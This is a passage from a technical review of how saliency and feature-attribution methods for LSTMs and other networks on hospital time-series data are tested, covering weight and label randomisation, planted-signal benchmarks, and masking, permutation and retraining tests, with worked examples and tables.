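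This stability doesn't show that the rankings reflect what the model learned. An LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so an untrained one might also rank the same data consistently wherever they appear in the sequence. Balestra and colleagues tested only trained networks. Repeating the experiment with random weights would show whether the stability depends on training.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) ran a randomisation test on tabular data in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They trained a network to predict which of 4,898 white wines tasters rated highly, using 11 measured properties of each wine, and then randomised the network layer by layer with ten random seeds. As the randomisation progressed, attributions from IG and gradient times input stayed similar to the originals for longer than those from removal-based methods such as Shapley values, which measure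 how the output changes when features are withheld.

The researchers also proved a limit on how much removal-based attributions can differ between two models *f* and *f*′. For Shapley values of *d* features, with withheld features replaced by baseline values,

$$\lVert \phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\;\sup_z |f(z)-f'(z)| .$$

With 11 features, two models whose predictions never differ by more than 0.01 have attributions at most 0.066 apart. A large change in these attributions therefore proves that the model's predictions changed somewhere. The theorem doesn't explain why the removal-based methods passed, because it sets a maximum change and passing requires a large one. Gradients can change a lot even when predictions barely change. Adding 0.001 sin(1000*x*) to a model's output changes every prediction by at most 0.001, but it can change the gradient by as much as 1.

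### Brain scans and medical images

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, ran both tests on convolutional networks that infer what people are doing or experiencing from their brain activity. They trained ten networks for each of three tasks. For the label test, they then trained networks on shuffled labels:

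| Task | Classes | True labels, test accuracy | Shuffled labels, training accuracy | Shuffled labels, validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or social rejection | 2 | 89.0% | 85.1% | 45.9% |
| Body part moved | 5 | 95.6% | 98.7% | 23.5% |
| Type of picture seen | 4 | 84.5% | 98.4% | 25.0% |

The networks had memorised most of the shuffled labels but were close to chance on new scans. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation were among the methods whose maps changed most in both tests. IG's maps changed somewhat less, though the researchers judged that it also did well. But when they deleted the highest-ranked parts of each scan, IG was more faithful than plain gradients, so the randomisation tests did not identify the most faithful method.

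Guided backpropagation had clearly failed on photographs. It may have passed here because these networks had only 8 or 16 filters per layer, whereas Nie and colleagues' proof that the method can recover its input relies on many filters.

In the label test, memorising the shuffled labels took 2,000 passes through the training data, while the ordinary networks were trained for only 40. Some of the difference between their maps may therefore come from the longer training rather than the shuffled labels. Training another network for 2,000 passes on the true labels would separate the two effects.

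On medical images, plain gradients did much worse. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) used a very accurate Inception v3 network (AUROC 0.98), the architecture on which Adebayo and colleagues had seen gradient maps change substantially. GradCAM maps changed greatly after layer-by-layer randomisation, but plain gradients and a smoothed form of IG did not change significantly. Retraining on randomly flipped labels gave a similar result. The study compared the maps by Spearman correlation and by their overlap with a box drawn around the abnormality. The overlap measure can miss changes in a map that had little overlap with the box before randomisation, but Spearman correlation does not have this problem.

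A method that passes on one kind of data can therefore fail on another, even with the same architecture.

The weight test also needs a threshold for how similar the maps can be before a method fails. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. For each method, the researchers calculated the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps that the trained network produced for different X-rays. The method passed if the similarity between its original and randomised maps fell below that average. This threshold is strict because maps of the same X-ray can resemble each other just by showing the structure of the image, which maps of different X-rays share less. A fairer threshold would be the similarity between the maps that two random networks produce for the same X-ray.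 The study also compared maps from separately trained networks to test repeatability.

### An untrained network with a good explanation score

Some studies score explanations instead of comparing maps, and these scores can fail to detect that a network is untrained. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) evaluated networks that remove artefacts, such as those caused by eye movements, from electrical recordings of the brain (EEG). Their explanation score combines four measures, including whether the attributions coincide with the artefact in time and whether deleting the highest-ranked samples matters. When they replaced one trained network with an untrained one, the signal-quality score fell by between 0.37 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the explanation score rose slightly.

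This may be partly because the team chose to explain the energy that the network removed, $\lVert y-f(y)\rVert^2$, where *y* is the recording and *f*(*y*) is the network's output. If an untrained network outputs almost zero for every recording, this energy is roughly $\lVert y\rVert^2$, and its gradient is 2*y*. The attributions are then largest where the signal is largest, which is often where the artefact is. The map would look right to an expert and would accurately explain the network's output, even though the network had learned nothing.

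Lam and colleagues ran this check on only one of their nine networks, which was not the LSTM. Among the trained networks, the LSTM had the highest average explanation score (0.65) and the lowest average signal-quality score (0.37). If a clinical score is higher for rankings that list abnormal results, an untrained LSTM could score well in the same way.

### A test for a cohort ranking

The two randomisation tests can be adapted to a cohort ranking. Take an LSTM that predicts death from 48 hours of data with 76 inputs per hour:

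1. Train ten LSTMs on the true labels, each with a different random seed. Rank the 76 features with each one, using the same test patients and the same rule for combining their attributions.
2. Create ten untrained LSTMs with the same design and rank the features with each of them.
3. Compare the rankings in pairs. The 45 pairs of trained networks give a ceiling, and the 45 pairs of random networks give a floor. The 100 pairs of one trained and one random network give the test result.
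4. In each trained network, randomise the output layer, then the recurrent weights as well, and finally the input weights. Rank the features after each stage, and repeat with several seeds.
5. Shuffle the labels between patients, train new networks and compare their rankings with those from step 1.

The ceiling shows how similar two rankings can be when both networks have learned the task. Correlated features such as creatinine and urea can swap places after retraining, so the ceiling may be well below 1. If the ceiling is no higher than the floor, the ranking is too unstable for the test to be very informative.

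Invented Spearman correlations for two cohort rankings show why both are needed:

| Pair of networks | Mean absolute gradient | Mean absolute IG |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and trained (ceiling) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Trained and random | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Random and random (floor) | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Both methods come close to the floor, so IG's correlation of 0.78 does not mean that it ignores the network. But the IG rankings of two random networks correlate at 0.75, so most of the ranking comes from the patients' data. The IG ranking looks more reproducible than the gradient ranking but contains less information about what the networks learned.

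The natural way to compare top-10 lists is to count the features they share. Two random lists of 10 from 76 features share 10 × 10 / 76 = 1.3 on average, and they share four or more only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that every feature is equally likely to make the list. With gradient times input, however, a column for a rare category scores zero for almost every patient, so it will rarely rank high in any network. If only 30 features had a realistic chance, two random lists would share 3.3 on average. It is therefore safer to measure the baseline overlap with random networks than to calculate it.

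### What each stage changes

Randomising the output layer alters only how the network combines its hidden units into a risk score. Randomising the recurrent weights, which are the same at every hour, also alters what information the network carries forward throughout the record. The input weights are randomised last because the features enter the network only through them.

A ranking can survive the first two stages for a good reason. In a simple recurrent network, the gradient at hour *t* is

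$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = q_t^\top W ,$$

where *W* holds the input weights and $q_t$ combines the effects of everything after them. If randomisation makes the entries of $q_t$ independent, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*₀, the gradient for feature *i* has standard deviation $s_0\lVert W_i\rVert$, where $W_i$ is that feature's column of weights. If training has made lactate's column three times as long as temperature's, lactate will tend to have a gradient three times as large, even with random output and recurrent weights. The LSTM's gates complicate the formula, but the same principle applies. Similarity should fall to the floor once the input weights are random too. If it remains well above the floor then, the likely cause is something that randomisation left in place, such as the biases.

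For the label test, shuffling the labels keeps the share of patients who died at 13%, whereas assigning them by coin flip would raise it to about 50%. If some patients have several stays, the analyst should keep all of each patient's stays in either the training or the test set, so that the network can't recognise a patient it has memorised.

Common safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping, can prevent the network from memorising the shuffled labels. Its gradients may then be close to zero and its ranking mostly noise. Turning the safeguards off solves this but changes the training procedure, so the analyst should also train a network on the true labels with the safeguards off.

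### One feature can win every patient without learning

A top-1 count can look decisive even when the model is random. In a linear model with 76 randomly drawn weights, the feature with the largest absolute weight ranks first for all 1,000 patients in a cohort, because the gradient is the same for every patient. A statistical test that treated the patients as independent would make this result highly significant, even though all 1,000 rankings come from a single random draw.

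In an untrained LSTM, the same feature can rank first for nearly all patients. With small random weights, the hidden values stay near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. Between −0.3 and 0.3, its slope stays between 0.91 and 1, so the gradients vary little between patients.

Using several seeds exposes the problem. For plain gradients on standardised inputs, the top-ranked feature will usually differ from one random network to the next. If lactate ranks first in nine of ten trained networks and in none of the random ones, its rank is probably a result of training. The number of networks in which lactate ranks first is better evidence of this than the number of patients for whom it ranks first in any one network.

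### Recent hours can dominate without learning

An untrained LSTM also favours recent data, because its forget gates usually start near 0.5. Some software sets the forget gate's initial bias to 1 instead of 0, which puts the gate at about 0.73. The table shows how much of the total weight along the cell path falls in the last 10 of 48 hours, assuming a constant gate and inputs with the same immediate effect at every hour.

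| Forget gate | Share of weight in the last 10 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (untrained, bias of 0) | 99.9% |
| 0.73 (untrained, bias of 1) | 96% |
| 0.95 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 25% |

If a study found 96% of its trained LSTM's saliency in the last 10 hours, that alone would not show that recent measurements matter most for survival, because an untrained network could produce the same result. The finding would reflect learning only if the trained network's pattern differed from that of untrained networks with the same initial settings.

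This bias can affect feature rankings too. With gradient times input, an untrained LSTM gives high scores to abnormal readings near the end of the record. If blood pressure often falls on the second day in the sickest patients, it will rank high in those patients even when the model is untrained.

A second kind of random network can help separate the LSTM's memory from the rest of what it learned. The analyst shuffles the entries within each trained weight matrix and leaves the biases unchanged. The forget gates then keep roughly their trained average, but the learned connections between features and hidden units are lost. If the feature ranking changes while the pattern over time stays similar, memory alone does not explain the original ranking.

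### Random controls for transformers

Researchers have applied the same kind of control to transformers, with mixed results. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, randomised Aurora, a large weather model, and IG's maps became almost constant in all 15 runs, which shows that they depended on the weights but left no pattern to compare with the original. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a transformer's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied them to transformers with random weights and found that automated scores of how interpretable the features are did not distinguish these transformers from trained ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned it, just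 as a sensible list of risk factors is weak evidence of what an LSTM learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the autoencoders themselves with random baselines. A control can also leave the trained model unchanged and randomise part of the measurement. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. They measured how closely each head's output aligned with the vector it had computed for the current word, then repeated the measurement with a vector from a random earlier word. In nine trained language models, the random word accounted for 48% to 63% of the alignment.

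## Tests with planted signals

Randomisation tests can show that a saliency map depends on a network's weights, but not that it highlights the features the network uses, because nobody knows those features in advance. Tests with planted signals therefore use artificial data. Researchers hide a signal in chosen cells of a grid of random numbers, train a network to detect it, and check whether the saliency map highlights those cells.

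### Planting a signal

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes the usual design. Each series is the sum of a background, such as random noise, and a pattern that differs between two classes and is zero outside a chosen window. The software records the window as the ground truth and scores each attribution map against it. One score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the window. A simpler one is whether the highest attribution falls there.

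If nothing outside the window distinguishes the classes, an accurate network must use some of the cells inside it, but not necessarily all of them. The answer key therefore gives the location of the signal without establishing which cells the network uses. Suppose each planted cell averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages *n* of these cells and checks the sign is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{n})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One cell gives 84% accuracy, three give 96% and nine give 99.9%. In a 50 × 50 grid with 875 planted cells, a network could exceed 95% accuracy while ignoring 872 of them, and a faithful map would leave out those 872 cells.

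A network can also respond to cells that contain only noise. Suppose a linear model sums all 2,500 cells with equal weight. The signal contributes +875 or −875, and the noise has a standard deviation of 50, so the model is almost never wrong. Its gradient is the same in every cell, so 65% of the saliency falls on cells that contain only noise. That map correctly describes the model's sensitivity to its inputs, but it would score poorly because the test compares it with the location of the predictive information.

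Researchers usually score a map only if the network is highly accurate, which excludes networks that have learned nothing. Many also report precision (the share of highlighted cells that are planted) separately from recall (the share of planted cells that are highlighted). If a network uses only three of the planted cells, a faithful map of it has very low recall but can have perfect precision. Neither safeguard helps with the linear model that responds to everything.

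Baer warns that a network may learn an unintended difference between the classes instead of the planted signal, which would make the test's answer key wrong. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted a section raised by 2 units that lasted 30 of 150 steps in one class and 60 in the other, and then standardised the data. If they standardised each series separately, the longer section would raise the mean more, leaving the background at about −0.57 in that class and −0.31 in the other. A network could then tell the classes apart from the background alone, and a faithful map would highlight cells outside the planted section.

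### Early, middle and late boxes

Ismail and colleagues used planted signals in their 2019 study of vanishing saliency. Each example was a grid of 100 features by 100 time steps, filled with noise of standard deviation 1. They added 1 to every cell in a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They trained several kinds of LSTM and used the absolute gradient as the saliency map.

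They scored each map against a reference map with 1 in every cell of the box and 0 elsewhere. The overlap score, weighted Jaccard similarity, compares the two maps cell by cell and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Identical maps score 1. The table gives accuracy, then overlap.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
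| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

Max pooling keeps each hidden unit's highest value over all steps, and self-attention takes a weighted combination of the hidden states.

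The plain LSTM was only 53.4% accurate on the early box that Ismail and colleagues use to illustrate vanishing saliency. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned almost nothing about the signal, and a saliency map that leaves the box blank may be correct. The same applies to the bidirectional LSTM on early and middle boxes. It may have been inaccurate because it used both halves' states at step 100, where the backward half has read only one step.

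On the middle box, by contrast, the plain LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, so it must have used the signal, yet the overlap was 0.000. An LSTM with max pooling had nearly perfect accuracy on all three boxes, but its overlap never exceeded 0.002.

A low overlap doesn't prove that a map ranks the cells badly, because the score depends on the size of the gradients. A map with 0.001 in every cell of the box and 0 elsewhere would rank the cells perfectly but have an overlap of 0.001. The study's other score helps here. It adds up the absolute differences between the map and the reference and divides by the number of cells in the box. Let *a* be the total saliency inside the box and *b* the total outside, both divided by the number of cells in the box. If no cell's saliency exceeds 1,

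$$\text{distance} = 1 - a + b, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{a}{1+b}.$$

A blank map has a distance of 1, and a distance above 1 means more saliency falls outside the box than inside. The plain LSTM scored 1.003 on middle boxes, so its map failed. A sample map in the study shows the saliency in the last few steps, which contained only noise.

The two equations also give a rough estimate of *a*/(*a* + *b*), the share of saliency inside the box. For the plain LSTM, this share is at most about 14% on middle boxes. On late boxes it is about 80%, so that map was much better than one would guess from its overlap of 0.019. With max pooling, the share is about 20% wherever the box is. These estimates assume that the researchers compared the map with the reference, as their description implies, although their printed overlap formula uses the absolute input values instead.

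The experiment doesn't show why the middle-box gradients were so small. They may have decayed while passing back through 30 steps of noise, or the units that stored the signal may have saturated. The study used only plain gradients, so it also doesn't show whether integrated gradients (IG) would have found the box.

Ismail and colleagues found a similar failure in brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained only on the rest period could not identify the task, so the scans from that period contained no useful information. Yet when an LSTM was given both periods, over 70% of the inputs in the top tenth by saliency came from the rest period.

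### Input-cell attention

Input-cell attention gives the LSTM a direct route to every earlier input. At step *t*, the network collects all the rows of the record so far in a matrix $X_t$ and computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t .$$

Each row of $A_t$ contains one weight for each step so far, and the weights add up to 1, so each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of the record up to step *t*. The LSTM receives $M_t$ instead of the current row $x_t$. In the experiments, the researchers averaged the rows of $M_t$, so the LSTM still received one value per feature. At the last step, the gradient can reach the first hour through $A_t$ without going through the forget gates in between.

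By the estimate above, 85% to 88% of the saliency fell inside the box for all three positions. For early boxes, part of this improvement came from a better network, since accuracy rose from 53.4% to 100%. The middle boxes give a fairer comparison because the plain LSTM was already 98.6% accurate.

When the position of the box varied between examples, input-cell attention reached 77.6% accuracy and self-attention reached 100%. Input-cell attention still had the higher overlap (0.104 against 0.060), so choosing a network by its maps would have meant choosing the less accurate one. Input-cell attention also can't correct the maps of an LSTM that a hospital already uses, because the hospital would have to train a new network and the new maps would explain only that network.

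### The right times but the wrong features

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, extended the test to 70 datasets by combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background, from noise to repeating waves. Each sample was a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. The signal filled over 35% of the cells in some arrangements, and less than 5% in others, where it was limited to a few features or a short period. They compared ten attribution methods on LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention, temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) and transformers, and reported results only for networks with over 95% accuracy.

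For each map, they selected the highest-ranked cells that together held a given percentage of the total saliency, replaced them with new values from the background process, and measured how far accuracy fell. Since they had generated the background themselves, the altered examples still looked like ordinary data. They repeated this in steps of 10 percentage points and compared the selected cells with the answer key.

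On LSTMs, removing input cells in the order of a saliency map lowered accuracy at about the same rate as removing them in random order, for every method, including plain gradients and IG. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did.

The maps identified informative time steps better than informative features. Within an informative step, they tended to highlight nearly every feature, so feature recall was high but precision was low. This is a serious problem for clinical rankings, which depend on telling features apart.

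The researchers describe the mathematical cause as an open question. One contributing factor may be the form of the gradient in a simple recurrent network, $q_t^\top W$ in the earlier formula. A large $q_t$ can enlarge the gradients of all the features at step *t*, while the input weights *W* are the same at every step. If the signal appears in different features in different examples, training has to give all of those features large weights. Each of them can then have a large gradient at an informative step, even if it contains only noise in that example.

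The network may also respond to the noise, as the linear model did. The signal filled at least 875 cells in the larger boxes, so a network could give weight to every feature and still be over 95% accurate. The accuracy threshold therefore can't rule out that low precision reflects what the network learned.

The recall scores also need care, because the researchers weighted them by saliency:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{saliency of the planted cells found}}{\text{saliency of all planted cells}} .$$

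If a map gives one of 100 planted cells a score of 1 and the other 99 a score of 0, finding that one cell gives a recall of 100%, rather than the 1% an ordinary count would give.

In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked cells reduced accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall in accuracy did not guarantee a good map either.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps could find the right times, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time steps and features separately. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any attribution method:

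1. Compute the ordinary saliency map.
2. Set all features at one time step to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The total is that step's time score. Repeat for every step.
3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one feature to zero, recompute the map and add up the changes again. This gives the feature score. Repeat for every feature at that step.
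4. Multiply the time score by the feature score. Steps below the threshold get zero.

For example, if hour 40 has a time score of 2 and feature scores of 0.9 for lactate and 0.1 for temperature, the final scores are 1.8 and 0.2.

The published table of gains is for a TCN, not an LSTM. The precision and recall figures are areas under curves, and higher values are better.

| Dataset and method | Precision | Recall |
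|---|---|---|
| Middle box, gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 |
| Middle box, rescaled gradient | 0.381 | 0.471 |
| Moving box, gradient | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| Moving box, rescaled gradient | 0.326 | 0.456 |

The improvement is clearest for the moving box, but precision is still low. If the middle-box figures come from the larger boxes, over 35% of the cells were informative, so even a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.35. Example maps for LSTMs also improved, though rescaling did not help SmoothGrad.

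The method takes much more computation than a plain gradient, which needs one map. Ismail and colleagues estimate that the method needs about *T* + *TN* maps when no time step is skipped, or 3,696 for a record with 48 hours and 76 inputs. Scoring features only in the top tenth of hours reduces this to about 413. A faster version removes each feature from all hours at once and needs only *T* + *N* maps, or 124.

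Rescaling also turns a plain gradient into a measure of how much a value affects the model's sensitivity to its inputs. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every input, so setting a value to zero doesn't change the map, and every rescaled score is zero. A feature that simply adds to the risk, whatever the other readings are, would rank last even if its effect were large. IG with a baseline of zero avoids this, because setting a value to zero removes at least that value's own attribution.

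### Frequencies and trends

Some patterns, such as dominant frequency and trend, extend over a whole series, whereas a box has a definite location. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) call these latent features. In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, they planted such features and found that IG, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME failed to explain them.

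A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose a network measures the power of a signal at frequency ω, and the signal is $x_t = \cos(\omega t + \varphi)$ over *T* steps that contain a whole number of cycles. The score and its gradient are

$$s = \Big|\sum_t x_t e^{-i\omega t}\Big|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = T x_t .$$

The saliency map is a copy of the signal, large at the peaks and troughs and zero in between, so a reader would conclude that the network detects peaks. The gradient is correct at every point, but a map over time cannot show that the frequency is what matters.

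Trends cause a similar problem. The slope of the best-fitting line through five hourly creatinine readings is

$$-0.2x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0x_3 + 0.1x_4 + 0.2x_5 .$$

If risk rises with the slope of creatinine, the map gives the middle reading zero and marks the first and last as most important, with opposite signs. A reader could easily mistake this for a network that responds to the values at two particular hours. A ranking by mean absolute gradient would still identify creatinine as important, but would not show that the network responds to a rise instead of a high level. The signed gradients would cancel when averaged, as in the earlier example of a rising heart rate.

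*What about the Latent Space?* (2023), the journal version of the study, used ten simulated tasks. Four depended on a distinctive segment and six on frequency, phase (where in its cycle a wave starts) or amplitude. An ordinary LSTM was 97.5% accurate on the frequency tasks and 99.8% on the amplitude tasks, so its uninformative maps there can't be due to a failure to learn. It was only 51.6% accurate on the phase tasks, so an uninformative map may have been correct, as with the early boxes. An LSTM with input-cell attention reached 95.1% on phase, and the researchers considered its attention weights consistently reliable.

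They recommend computing the suspected property first and giving it to the network as an input. For hospital records, this could mean adding the 12-hour change in creatinine as a separate column, so the network can use the trend directly and the trend gets its own gradient score.

*Time series saliency maps* (2025) adapts IG to score a signal's frequencies instead of its time points. In its example, a convolutional network separates waves of different frequencies. The time map is hard to interpret, but the frequency map correctly highlights only the 1 Hz component for one class. Frequency scores are more useful for brain or heart recordings than for data on an hourly grid, which can't represent any cycle shorter than two hours.

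### Newer benchmarks

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) report results that partly contradict the poor results for recurrent networks. In *TIMING*, they tested attribution methods on a single-layer GRU using Switch-Feature, a dataset in which the informative feature changes over time. The table includes their own method, also called TIMING, a version of IG that keeps some stretches of the record unchanged along the path from the baseline. Two other methods, Extrmask and ContraLSP, learn which points to hide.

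| Method | Precision | Recall | Cumulative change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| Extrmask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
| IG | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |

IG's precision of 0.918 shows that it can find planted signals in a recurrent network. Its recall was less than half that, which may mean that it missed much of the signal or that the GRU didn't use all of it. The last column helps to separate these explanations by giving the sum of the absolute changes in the prediction as the researchers removed points one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. IG did better than ContraLSP by this measure, although ContraLSP found about twice as much of the planted signal. Jang and colleagues note that a model may not use the points that generated the labels, and they put more weight on the change in prediction.

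The two kinds of score also disagreed when Baer and colleagues planted raised levels, pulses, waves and trends in single-variable series. They tested gradients, IG and occlusion, which removes parts of the input, on convolutional networks. Averaged over methods and networks, maps matched the answer key better for the class with the longer or stronger signal in seven of eight datasets. But when the researchers altered the highest- and lowest-ranked points and compared the effects, the other class scored better in six of the eight. For individual series, the average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

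Some of this disagreement may come from which time steps the tests count as correct. In the task with raised sections of 30 and 60 steps, both convolutional networks classified every test series correctly, yet IG did worse than random for the longer sections. Baer and colleagues suggest that the maps focus on the points where the level changes. A network could measure a section's length from its two ends alone, in which case a faithful map would leave most of the section blank. The network could also use the shifted background described earlier.

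Other recent tests don't show whether gradients can identify the right clinical features. *TimeSliver*, a 2026 comparison of attribution methods, uses synthetic data with labels for the important time points but not for the important features. *TimeX++* (2024) shows an example in which integrated gradients highlights overly large areas of a series whose class depends on rising and falling stretches.

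A closer test for hospital models would keep real patient records, with their missing values, carried-forward results and correlated features, and plant only the outcome. For example, an analyst could label a patient positive if lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L between hours 10 and 20, and train an LSTM to predict that label. The analyst could then substitute other patients' lactate readings and see whether the network's accuracy fell to chance. If it didn't, the network would be getting some of its information from other inputs, such as blood pressure or the lactate mask, and a map that highlighted those inputs might be right.

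## Tests that remove or permute features in real records

Because real patient records have no planted signal to check a ranking against, researchers change the highest-ranked inputs and measure the effect on the network's predictions or accuracy. If changing randomly chosen inputs has at least as large an effect, the test gives no evidence that the ranking is faithful.

### Masking, permuting and retraining

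In masking, the analyst replaces a patient's highest-ranked inputs with an uninformative value, such as the population average, and reruns the network without retraining it. A large change in the predicted risk suggests that the network was using those inputs.

However, the altered record may be unlike any real one. In the example grid from the first section, one creatinine result of 1.8 mg/dL fills hours 2 to 4. If the analyst replaces only the value at hour 4 with 1.0, the record falsely shows the kidneys recovering within an hour. A network that responds to trends may change its prediction because of this apparent recovery rather than because it lost information.

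Permutation also keeps the network fixed, but it swaps a feature's values between patients and measures how much worse the predictions become across the cohort. For feature *i*, the importance is

$$I_i=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\Big[\mathcal L\big(y^{(j)},F(x^{(j)}_{i\leftarrow l})\big)-\mathcal L\big(y^{(j)},F(x^{(j)})\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the prediction error (loss), $y^{(j)}$ is patient *j*'s outcome, and $x^{(j)}_{i\leftarrow l}$ is that patient's record with feature *i* taken from another patient *l*. Each value now comes from a real patient, but the combination may be impossible, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic.

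Permutation importance and gradients can disagree even when both are correct, because permutation measures how much a feature helps the network predict, while the gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to that feature. In *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, Sood and Craven (2021) show that for additive models with independent features and squared error, a feature's expected permutation importance is twice the covariance between the outcome and the feature's contribution to the prediction. If an overfitted network adds 0.5 × sodium to its score although sodium is unrelated to the outcome, sodium has a gradient of 0.5 but an expected permutation importance of zero.

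Correlated features lower each other's permutation importance. If a network correctly predicts an outcome as the average of two identical inputs, permuting one of them raises the squared error only a quarter as much as permuting both together.

Hooker and colleagues (2019) introduced the third design, remove and retrain (ROAR), for image classifiers. The analyst removes the highest-ranked inputs from both the training and the test data, trains a new network, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. Because the new network is trained on records with gaps, the altered test records resemble its training data.

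But the new network need not work like the old one. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, argue that retraining shows properties of the dataset, such as how redundant its features are, and not necessarily which features the original network used. Suppose creatinine and urea predict death equally well, and a network relies only on creatinine:

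| Feature removed | Masking | Permutation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Prediction changes | Accuracy falls | Little effect, because the new network uses urea |
| Urea | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Both | Prediction changes | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

ROAR can also err in the opposite direction, by passing a ranking that doesn't explain any network. The odds ratio in Hardt and colleagues' study ranked test results without using the network, but removing the highest-ranked results could well lower a retrained network's accuracy.

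### Gradients and permutation in mixLSTM

Oh and colleagues applied both gradients and permutation to their mixLSTM, a recurrent model that blends the weights of several LSTM cells in proportions that change from hour to hour. It predicts respiratory failure, shock and death in hospital from the 76-input grid described earlier. They ranked the 12 continuous features by the absolute value of each feature's summed input gradients. They then permuted features in 12-hour blocks and measured the fall in AUROC, partly because they considered gradients a poor measure for categorical inputs.

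The paper reports similar overall trends from the two methods but gives no rank correlation, and the results clearly differ for temperature. For mortality, temperature ranked last of the 12 features by gradient. By permutation, breathing rate was the most important feature at the start of the stay, but temperature overtook it later.

The difference may arise because positive and negative gradients cancel when summed. Fever and low body temperature can both be dangerous, so temperature gradients may cancel, as in the potassium example, but permuting temperature would still reduce accuracy. Averaging the absolute gradients instead would test this explanation.

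Permuting each 12-hour block separately probably also biases the comparison against slowly changing features. Suppose a feature stays constant for 48 hours and the network gives its four blocks equal weight. By the same calculation as for the two identical inputs, permuting one block raises the squared error by only a sixteenth as much as permuting all four. The four block scores then add up to a quarter of the feature's full importance, while a feature that matters in only one block keeps all of its importance. The exact fractions don't apply to AUROC, but the bias should be similar. Summed gradients don't have this bias, because the gradients from all four blocks add up.

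The results for the other two outcomes are less certain. Only about 33 of the 549 test patients developed respiratory failure and about 47 of the 786 developed shock, so small differences between features could easily be due to chance. For respiratory failure, a part of the Glasgow coma scale initially ranked highest by permutation. The gradient ranking could not have shown this because it left out categorical features.

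In both analyses, importance varied most in the early hours of the stay. This is consistent with vanishing saliency because mixLSTM makes a prediction at every hour, so only a few time steps separate early inputs from the early predictions.

### Thirty-one features in a mortality LSTM

Sood and Craven applied permutation to a standard LSTM from Harutyunyan and colleagues' mortality benchmark. Their method, TIME, works in stages:

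1. Swap a feature's whole 48-hour series between patients, and repeat with 200 permutations to test whether the loss rises by more than chance.
2. If it does, search for the shortest stretch of hours that accounts for nearly all of the effect.
3. Shuffle the hours within that stretch to test whether their order matters.

TIME identified 31 of the 76 features as important. The researchers set the expected share of false discoveries at 10%, so about three of the 31 may be wrong. The important hours were almost always recent, and for some features the order of those hours mattered, which suggests that the LSTM responds to trends.

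To check the selection, the LSTM was retrained on only the 31 features, with the hours outside the important stretches set to zero. Its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original. Twenty LSTMs trained on random selections of 31 features and time windows averaged 0.801, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

TIME's selection was clearly better than the random selections, but those still kept 89% of the original LSTM's advantage over guessing (0.301 of 0.338) because the grid contains so much overlapping information. A retraining test therefore has limited ability to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one. The result also shows only that the selected inputs are sufficient for a new LSTM. The evidence that the original LSTM used them comes from the permutation step.

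Sood and Craven did not compare TIME with gradients, so their study doesn't show whether a gradient ranking would have found the same 31 features. Their results do suggest that the benchmark LSTM makes little use of early data. A gradient map might highlight recent hours only because saturation makes the saliency of earlier hours vanish, but permutation substitutes real values and measures the loss of accuracy.

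### A mask optimised for the test

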